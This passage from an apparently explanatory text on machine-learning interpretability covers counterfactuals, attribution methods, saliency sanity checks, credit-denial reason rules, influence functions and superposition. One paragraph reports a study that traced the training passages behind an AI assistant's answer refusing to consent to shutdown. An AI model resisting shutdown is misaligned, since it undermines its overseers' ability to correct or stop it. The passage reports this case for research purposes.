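Verifiers can also find sufficient reasons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time, fixing an input again if the verifier can't prove that the decision stays the same. The resulting set has no superfluous inputs but may not be the smallest possible, and the guarantee holds only while the released inputs stay within a chosen distance of their original values. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) extends sufficient reasons to larger networks by using approximate bounds to discard irrelevant inputs. Its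 explanations may contain superfluous inputs, so it also estimates how far each explanation could be from a minimal one.

### What faster searches give up

Most counterfactual software uses approximate search instead of an exact solver. It may follow the network's gradient, which shows how small changes in each input affect the output, or try many altered inputs and keep the best. These methods can return a change that doesn't flip the decision, one that is much larger than necessary, or nothing.

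Ignatiev and colleagues tested three of these methods on their small networks. The most successful, DiCE, always flipped the decision and changed 2.1 inputs on average. A widely used gradient method succeeded in 89% of cases and changed 20 inputs on average, partly because it searches for small changes rather than for changes to only a few inputs.

In the larger comparison by Pal and colleagues, a method adapted from attacks on image classifiers found a usable answer 94% of the time. It found a usable answer within 5% of the shortest distance achieved by any of the fast methods in only 41% of all cases. Two other attack methods mostly flipped the decision by breaking the rules about which inputs could change and how, which might mean lowering a borrower's age.

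Their own method, DASH, did better on these data, with a median time of 0.06 seconds. It found a usable answer in all 3,448 cases where an exact method had proved the optimum, and 83% of those answers were within 1% of the optimum. On a wider network with more than 100,000 weights and gene-activity data as inputs, the adapted attack method beat DASH on two of three measures of distance. DASH also can't prove that no answer exists, so if it finds nothing, the bank doesn't know whether any change would have got the borrower the loan.

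## Which inputs produced this answer?

A counterfactual shows a rejected borrower what would have to change, but the borrower may instead want to know how much each input variable contributed to the rejection. In a logistic regression, the contributions are the terms of the sum, such as the 0.7 for smoking in the illness model. A network's log-odds don't split into one term per input, so researchers have devised several ways to calculate similar scores, called attributions. The main methods give identical scores for a logistic regression, but they can give different scores for a network with a single neuron.

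### Four ways to score an input

Each method takes one case, such as one borrower, and scores every input. The methods also need a baseline, which is a case that stands for "nothing there". Here the baseline sets every input to zero.

Gradient times input multiplies an input's value by its gradient, the rate at which the log-odds change when that input alone changes slightly.

Removal sets one input to zero, leaves the others alone, and records how much the log-odds drop.

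Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the case. It averages each input's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the input's value.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation switches the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time and measures how much each switch changes the log-odds. An input's Shapley value is the average change from switching that input, over all possible orders. SHAP is a popular program for calculating these values.

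| Method | Score for input j |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xⱼ × gⱼ(x) |
| Removal | f(x) − f(x with xⱼ set to 0) |
| Integrated gradients | xⱼ × average of gⱼ(tx) as t goes from 0 to 1 |
| Shapley value | average change in f when xⱼ is switched on, over all orders |

Here f is the log-odds and gⱼ is the gradient for input j.

In a logistic regression, the log-odds are f(x) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ. The gradient for input j is bⱼ everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give bⱼxⱼ. Switching input j between zero and its actual value changes the log-odds by bⱼxⱼ whatever the other inputs are, so removal and Shapley values give bⱼxⱼ too. For the 50-year-old smoker, every method gives 2.5 for age and 0.7 for smoking.

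### The same four methods on a network

When both inputs of the XOR network are on, its log-odds are −1 and its answer is "no". Both hidden neurons are active, so the gradient for each input is 2 − 4 = −2, and gradient times input gives each a score of −2. Switching x₁ off would raise the log-odds from −1 to 1, so removal also gives x₁ a score of −2.

Integrated gradients starts with both inputs at zero. Over the first half of the line, only h₁ is active and the gradient is 2. Over the second half, h₂ is also active and the gradient is −2, so the average gradient is zero. The Shapley value is also zero, because x₁ raises the log-odds by 2 if it comes first and lowers them by 2 if it comes second.

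All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removal measures the difference x₁ made, given that x₂ was on. Gradient times input extends the effect of a tiny change in x₁ to its full value. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference in log-odds between the case and the baseline among the inputs. In this example the log-odds are −1 at both, so that difference is zero.

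Switching off either input flips the answer, so the zeros don't mean that neither input mattered. Adding up the two scores of −2 would also be wrong, because the two inputs together have not lowered the log-odds at all. The direction of x₁'s effect depends on x₂, which no single score can show.

The four methods can even give four different answers. Consider a model with one neuron, log-odds = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), and both inputs on:

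| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The log-odds are 1 with both inputs on and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are equal for the two inputs because neither input changes the log-odds without the other. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a higher score because the log-odds rise faster with x₂ once the neuron is active. Only these two methods' scores add up to the actual change of 1.

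Gradient times input can also give a score of zero to an input that mattered. Suppose a credit network counts savings only up to a ceiling. For a borrower far above the ceiling, a small change in savings doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and so is the score for savings. Yet the network might have rejected the same borrower if they had no savings.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Removal takes one extra run of the model per input, while an exact Shapley value may require running the model with every combination of inputs switched on and off. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so software estimates the value from a sample of them.

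### What counts as absent

Zero is only one possible baseline. SHAP typically uses the training data instead, which means averaging the scores over many baselines. If the XOR network's four input pairs are equally common, each input's Shapley value at (1, 1) is −½ instead of 0. If only the pairs that get a "yes" are used as baselines, it is −1.

A baseline is harder to choose for text. In the review "the food was not bad", deleting "not" leaves a complaint, but deleting "bad" leaves a fragment that may be rare in the training data. Replacing the word with a blank or a different word might give a different score. The words also interact, as the XOR inputs do. "Bad" is a complaint by itself but part of mild praise after "not", so its contribution depends on the word before it.

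A language model's attention mechanism gives each earlier word piece a weight, which sets how much the calculation draws on it. These weights look like ready-made attributions. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers began to visualise them and soon disagreed about whether attention was enough to explain a model. One reason for doubt is that an attention weight shows where information came from but not what later layers did with it.

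### LIME

Another approach is to find something like coefficients that hold only near one case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. LIME doesn't use the original model's weights, so it also works on closed models.

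The coefficients depend on how far the copies stray from the case. For the XOR network at (1, 1), with a very large number of copies and no penalty on the coefficients, they would be:

| How the copies differ from the case | Coefficient of each input |
|---|---|
| Tiny random changes | −2 |
| Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.32 | −1.95 |
| Random changes with a standard deviation of 1 | −1.2 |
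| Each input on or off at random, all copies weighted equally | 0 |

The standard deviation of 0.32 matches the one Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used to test LIME on rescaled data in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They made 100 copies of each case and penalized large coefficients. Both choices also affect the result, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients and a new set of 100 copies changes them slightly.

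An analyst can at least check how well the linear model fits the copies. In the bottom row of the table, it predicts no better than a constant, so its coefficients of zero don't mean the inputs are irrelevant.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Researchers usually display attributions for an image as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels stand out. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing.

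In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, block by block, starting at the output, and recalculated the maps after each step. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. Since randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, a useful map should change a great deal.

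| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient | Hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines the previous two | Hardly changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled almost at once, but the object stayed visible |

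Guided backpropagation produced maps that closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained network. Gradient times input and integrated gradients kept the object visible because both multiply gradients by pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible.

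In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for genuine explanations.

The test images may be part of the problem. If an image contains a single object, a map can pick out that object whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps then highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version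 of the test, so guided backpropagation's failure in the original test doesn't show that it always ignores the network.

Passing the test proves little either, because the test can expose a method that ignores the weights but can't show that a method uses them correctly. Even a method that scored pixels with an arbitrary formula based on the weights would produce different maps after randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless took low similarity between a new image classifier's maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

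### Predicting the model's behaviour from its attributions

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

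Two small networks with a single input x show how the proof works:

A: log-odds = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

B: log-odds = −2ReLU(x) + 4ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, network A's log-odds rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, while network B's fall from 0 to −1 and return to 0. With a baseline of zero, any method whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline must therefore give x = 1 a score of zero in both networks. But if x were a borrower's income and the output were the log-odds of loan approval, a small raise from x = 1 would hurt the borrower under A and help under B.

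The proof generalises this trick. It fixes any behaviour near the case, then changes the function further from the case until the attribution reaches any chosen value. ReLU networks are flexible enough to allow this. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether raising the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, and no rule for guessing can beat chance in the worst case.

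A linear model has a constant slope for each input, so its attributions are correct. The plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes, and correctly gives −2 for A and +2 for B, but it doesn't measure the effect of larger changes.

The theorem allows for functions more contrived than those a network would normally learn, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and computed attributions for 20 cases. To find the right answers, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change and which inputs the network was especially sensitive to.

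SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance. The image result applies only to single pixels, and an attribution map might still pick out a useful region when its individual pixels are unreliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly, then answering it by running the model on altered inputs. In one example, the question is whether varying any one of ten pixels by 5% could change the output by more than 1%. For models whose output never changes faster than their inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such cases with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small network but could take a lot of compute for a large language model.

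### Attributions as summary statistics

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve them.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, propose treating an explanation as a summary statistic. An attribution reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, much as an average reduces a large dataset to one number. An average leaves out much of the dataset, and neither the mean nor the median is the one true summary of people's incomes. Statisticians know which questions each one answers, and Bordt and colleagues want it to be equally clear which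 questions each kind of explanation answers.

One view is that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an everyday idea precise and the link between the two is clear. A counterfactual meets this standard because it answers the question "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" On this view, most attribution methods fail. They are all meant to show which inputs were important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

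Bordt and colleagues contrast this with the definition of a computable function. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions that looked different and then proved them equivalent, which suggested that the mathematicians had captured the idea. Definitions of attribution, however, stop agreeing as soon as the model is not linear.

Another way to justify a definition is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one formula has them all, as supporters of Shapley values do. The theorem is valid, but the listed properties don't include predicting what happens when an input changes, and they don't determine which baseline to use.

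Bordt and colleagues' verdict seems too harsh on removal, which answers a clear question about a single change. The Shapley value also has an exact meaning, as an average over the orders in which inputs can be switched on, but few borrowers would ask for that average. The proposal from Bordt and colleagues also shows why logistic regression seems easier to explain. Multiplying a coefficient by its input's value answers all four methods' questions at once, so nobody has to specify which question they meant.

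Bordt and colleagues add that analysts should use an existing statistic if there is one for their question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups equally should measure that directly, since a zero attribution for ethnicity doesn't prove that the model is fair. They also doubt that attributions suit the general public, given how often even scientists misread a p-value. The opposing view is that algorithmic explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions, which credit law comes close to requiring.

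### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down an application to give the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. According to the regulation's text, quoted in a post on BankersOnline, the reasons must be specific, and it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

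The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for denying credit from a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

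The invented credit model can serve as a scorecard for the same rejected borrower. The averages here are also invented:

| Factor | This borrower | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall from just passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −2.0 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Other loan | −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
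| Savings | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Steady job | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.05 | None | None |

If the lender compares the borrower with people who barely passed, the missed payment is the first reason and the lack of a guarantor is the second. If it compares the borrower with everyone, the missed payment still comes first, but the second reason is the lack of savings. Both lists are legitimate because they use the same attribution, coefficient times value, with values measured from different baselines.

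The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it scored and include every principal one, even if the applicant can't see how that factor relates to repayment. They don't have to help the applicant get a loan next time. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

A lender that uses a neural network can't compare points for each factor, because the network doesn't assign them. The commentary lets a lender use any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes, but both of these assume a score for each factor. One candidate is Shapley values with people who narrowly passed as the baseline, because on a scorecard these values exactly match the shortfalls in the table.

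The choice of baseline can determine whether a refused applicant gets any reasons at all. Suppose the XOR network approved loans and refused someone with both inputs on. If the baseline had both inputs off, each input's Shapley value would be zero. If the baseline were approved applicants, half with only x₁ on and half with only x₂ on, each value would be −1, and the lender could report both inputs as reasons.

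Two CFPB circulars used to give guidance on this subject. Circular 2022-03 covered refusal notices from creditors who use complex algorithms, including AI, and 2023-03 covered the use of sample forms for those notices. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal covered 67 documents, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice didn't dispute the content of any of them.

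The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation itself. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The agency removed the test for policies that are neutral on paper but harm one group more than another, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. None of them affects the requirement to give specific reasons. Lenders with complex models therefore have the same duty as before, but less official advice on how to meet it.

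PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An attribution alone wouldn't reveal this, because it would list "rental history" and not the characteristic it stands in for.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A bank can provide that data without calculating attributions, and a customer can challenge a wrongly recorded missed payment without knowing how much it affected the decision.

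## Which training examples produced this answer?

A refused customer can check the data a bank holds on them, but the bank's model was trained on other people's records. The last of the seven questions for a logistic regression was which records most influenced the fit. Statisticians usually approach this by asking what the model would have predicted without a given record. One line of arithmetic per record gives a good answer for a logistic regression, but researchers studying neural networks have had to work out what their estimates measure.

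### Deleting one record

An analyst could delete each record in turn and refit the model, which would take 570 refits for the sample of 285 smokers and 285 non-smokers. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, showed how to approximate the results from numbers the software already has after a single fit, so that they are essentially "free for the asking". SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, gives the formula:

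coefficients with the record − coefficients without it ≈ V x (y − p) / (1 − h)

V is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, x holds the record's inputs (plus a 1 for the intercept), and y − p is its residual. The correction h is the record's leverage, p(1 − p) x′Vx, which is usually high when the inputs are unusual.

Suppose the analyst deletes one smoker who fell ill. The residual is 0.69, the leverage is 1/285, and the smoking entry of Vx is 1/61.0. The smoking coefficient therefore falls by about 0.69/61.0, or 0.011, from 0.700 to 0.689, and a refit gives almost the same value. The predicted risk for 50-year-old smokers drops by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the risk for non-smokers stays the same. Deleting a smoker who stayed well would raise the coefficient by only 0.005, because that outcome was less surprising.

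The formula is less accurate for very influential records. If the sample had ten smokers and only one of them fell ill, the formula would give a drop of 1.1 in the coefficient for deleting that person. But no ill smokers would remain, so the coefficient would actually have no finite value. According to statsmodels, the approximation understates large changes, but influential records still stand out clearly.

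### The same formula for a network

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a general version of this idea to neural networks. When training has reached a minimum of the loss, the slopes of the individual examples' losses cancel out. Removing one example upsets the balance, and the weights must move until the remaining slopes cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature:

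weights without the example − weights with it ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹g

Here n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the removed example's loss (one slope per weight), and H is the Hessian, a matrix of the average loss's curvatures. Multiplying the result by the gradient of a particular answer's loss estimates the effect on that answer.

In a logistic regression, g is −x(y − p) and H⁻¹/n is V. The influence function is then Pregibon's formula with the subtraction reversed and without the leverage correction, which hardly matters in a large dataset.

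Koh and Liang showed that influence can reveal a problem that isn't obvious from the coefficients. They used a logistic regression with 127 inputs and data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 young children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model trained on this altered data misjudged many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child didn't look suspicious, since 14 others were larger. But when they calculated each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

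The calculation is much harder for a network. For a network with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so Koh and Liang approximated H⁻¹g without writing out the matrix. They tested the method on a digit classifier with 2,616 weights by removing each of the 100 most influential examples and continuing training from the existing weights. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

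### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that H has an inverse there, and that training has reached it. A network's loss can have many minima, so retraining from a different start may lead to a different one. H is often singular, for the same reasons as the information matrix, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small number to the diagonal of H so that it can be inverted, but also changes what the formula estimates.

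Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the effects of retraining in larger image classifiers. They trained each network with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network, from shallow to deep | Digits, with decay | Digits, without | Photographs, with decay | Photographs, without |
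|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks. Weight decay helped on the digits but not consistently on the photographs. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little.

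On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Retraining was also an unreliable basis for comparison there. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could easily exceed the effect of removing one. The low correlations therefore don't show how much of the error came from the influence estimates.

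### The question influence functions answer

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining to three differences. Influence functions start from the trained weights instead of random ones, damping keeps the weights close to their trained values, and the calculation leaves out the improvement that further training would bring anyway. The approximations in the calculation itself contributed much less.

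Influence functions therefore answer a different question: how would the trained network change if we made it fit one example less well, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they are now? Bae and colleagues call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights that minimise

average change in predictions − (1/n) × loss on the example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current weights

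where the first term uses a measure of change suited to the loss, and λ is the amount of damping. They tested influence functions against all three versions of the question on digit classifiers:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
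| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are erratic, partly because the researchers removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, and most of these probably had little effect. Agreement with the PBRF is much stronger. In a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, all the differences were small, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between the questions.

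Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a language model could have imitated their style without seeing their books, because the answer depends on how the model would behave if it were retrained with many passages removed at once.

### Influence in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the activations entering the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix would have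 a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total.

Calculating a gradient for every training passage also took a lot of computation. Grosse and colleagues compressed the gradients of the answers they wanted to explain, so that they could examine dozens of answers in one pass through the training text. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the text.

In one of the answers, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages had only words or phrases in common with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about how Anglicans in the newly independent United States chose their first bishop. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive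 in a desert. In the larger models, English passages also influenced answers in Korean and Turkish.

Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests that the models weren't just reciting a few memorised texts. It also depended heavily on word order. A passage that mentions the first US president and then names George Washington can influence the completion "George Washington", but one that gives the name before the description has almost no influence.

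Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, on small networks and the 810-million-weight model, because retraining would have taken too much computation. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training. They also analysed only some of the weights, in models that had not had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The Hal passage may help explain why the model could write a refusal, but not why the assistant gave one.

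### Retraining on samples and searching the text

Researchers can avoid these approximations by training many models on random subsets of the data. As Barez and colleagues explain, the datamodels method then fits a linear regression that predicts the output for one test case. The regression has one yes/no input per training example, for whether the subset included it, and the input's coefficient is that example's influence. Researchers can check the regression by training models on new subsets and comparing its predictions with those models' outputs. Training so many models takes too much computation for the method to be used on a large language model.

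According to Barez and colleagues, TRAK is about as accurate as datamodels but needs much less computation. It approximates a trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by random projection. TRAK can then estimate influences much as Pregibon did, and it averages them over a few trained networks to reduce the effect of chance. TracIn needs no extra training or matrix inversion. At each saved stage of the training run, it measures how well the gradient of a training example lines up with that of the test case, then adds up the results. It may be less accurate because it uses only the saved stages.

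OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training text, but it doesn't estimate their influence on the output. To search quickly, it uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows, so software can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. With four trillion positions, a lookup takes about 42 steps. In one example, a model's biography of Celine Dion contained the phrase "Her career took off when she won the 1988", which OLMoTrace found in the training data.

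Anyone with the training text can confirm such a match. But the match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, and the method can't trace a translation or an argument that the model assembled from many sources. It also requires the full training text, which is rarely released, even for open models.

### Tests that remove the data

To test an influence method on factual answers, researchers often check whether it finds documents that state the fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises the modest results so far. One study found such documents among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another, an ordinary keyword search found them more reliably than TrackStar, an influence method. But a document can state a fact without having taught it to the model, so these results are weaker evidence against influence functions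 than they seem.

Sindlinger and colleagues therefore first established which sentences a model had learned something from. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. For example, if only the first model preferred "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", it had probably learned the rule from the sentences left out of the second model's training text. They then tested whether three influence methods could find those sentences. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and the size of the model. Because the test requires training models from scratch, they used small ones, trained on at most 5.6 billion word pieces.

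Removing one example at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If a hundred web pages state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them. In a 2026 study described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues removed groups instead. For 15 grammatical patterns, they first set aside the sentences that showed the pattern directly. Removing the most influential of the remaining sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

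Newer methods such as MAGIC and SOURCE follow the training run and are meant to give estimates closer to the results of actual retraining, but they are hard to apply to many answers at once. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it helps developers decide what to train on. A method could do well by that standard even if it ranked individual examples poorly, as long as it identified the right groups of examples.

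## What do the parts inside a network represent and compute?

Training examples influence a network's answers by changing its weights, but an influence score doesn't show what the changed weights do. Each coefficient in a logistic regression refers to an input variable that people named in advance, whereas a network's hidden neurons have no assigned meanings. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what a neuron represents, and they disagree about whether single neurons are the right parts to examine.

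### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The simplest experiment is to run the network on many inputs, pick out those that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Early results were encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and detectors of more complex patterns in the deeper layers. Other researchers examined neurons in early language models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

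Many other neurons had no obvious theme. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Specialists call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron is like a column in a table of patients that records smoking for some people and cholesterol for others. An analyst could still fit a coefficient to that column but could not say what effect the coefficient measured.

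### Superposition

For several years the leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may need to represent more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. According to the hypothesis, it represents each property as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons, rather than with a single neuron. A property represented this way is called an internal feature.

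Suppose a layer passes on only two numbers, and the rest of the network needs to know three things about a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it contains a date. We can draw two numbers as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and three arrows fit at angles of 120° to each other:

French = (1, 0)

law = (−0.5, 0.87)

date = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text has several of the properties, the layer passes on the sum of their arrows. To read one property, a later neuron takes the dot product of the layer's vector and that property's arrow. It multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together and adds the two products. ReLU then turns negative results into zero.

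| Text | Vector | Reading for French | Reading for law | Reading for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, it can be recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Neither of the two numbers represents a single property. The first, for example, goes up for French and down for both of the other properties.

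Packing three properties into two numbers helps only if the properties are rare. Suppose each is independently present with probability p. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared errors then total 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. All three are present with probability p³, and the squared errors then total 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give French and law a number each and always guess p for the date, which has an average error of p(1 − p). The two averages are equal when p is one third. At p = 0.1, the error from packing is less than a fifth of the alternative's, but at p = 0.5 it is more than twice as large.

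Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to compress features into fewer numbers and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them than there were numbers, often arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

Larger layers have room for many more features. In a layer with 1,000 numbers, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, and the number of directions that overlap this little grows exponentially with the size of the layer. If 25 other features are present at full strength, they typically disturb the reading of a feature by about 0.16, which is small compared with the reading of 1 it gives at full strength. A large network could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons,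 as long as only a few are present at a time. If networks work this way, researchers have to find the directions before they can name the features.

### Probes

When researchers already know which property they want to find, they can use a probe, which is usually a logistic regression. To look for "in French", they run the network on texts labelled French or not French, record a layer's activations, and fit

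log-odds of French = a + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + bₙhₙ

A probe's inputs are the network's activations, and its coefficients together give a direction. According to Barez and colleagues, a line of research that flourished between 2016 and 2019 used probes to check whether activations contained information such as grammatical categories, semantic roles and sentence length. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues used the sizes of a probe's coefficients to pick out individual neurons that had learned a concept.

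An analyst can examine a probe's coefficients like those of any other logistic regression, but they have the same problems. If a layer has 4,096 activations and there are only 1,000 labelled texts, a probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large coefficients and test the probe on texts it wasn't fitted to. Activations also carry overlapping information, as smoking and the nicotine test did, so quite different sets of coefficients may predict equally well, and a large coefficient doesn't prove that its neuron matters more than others.

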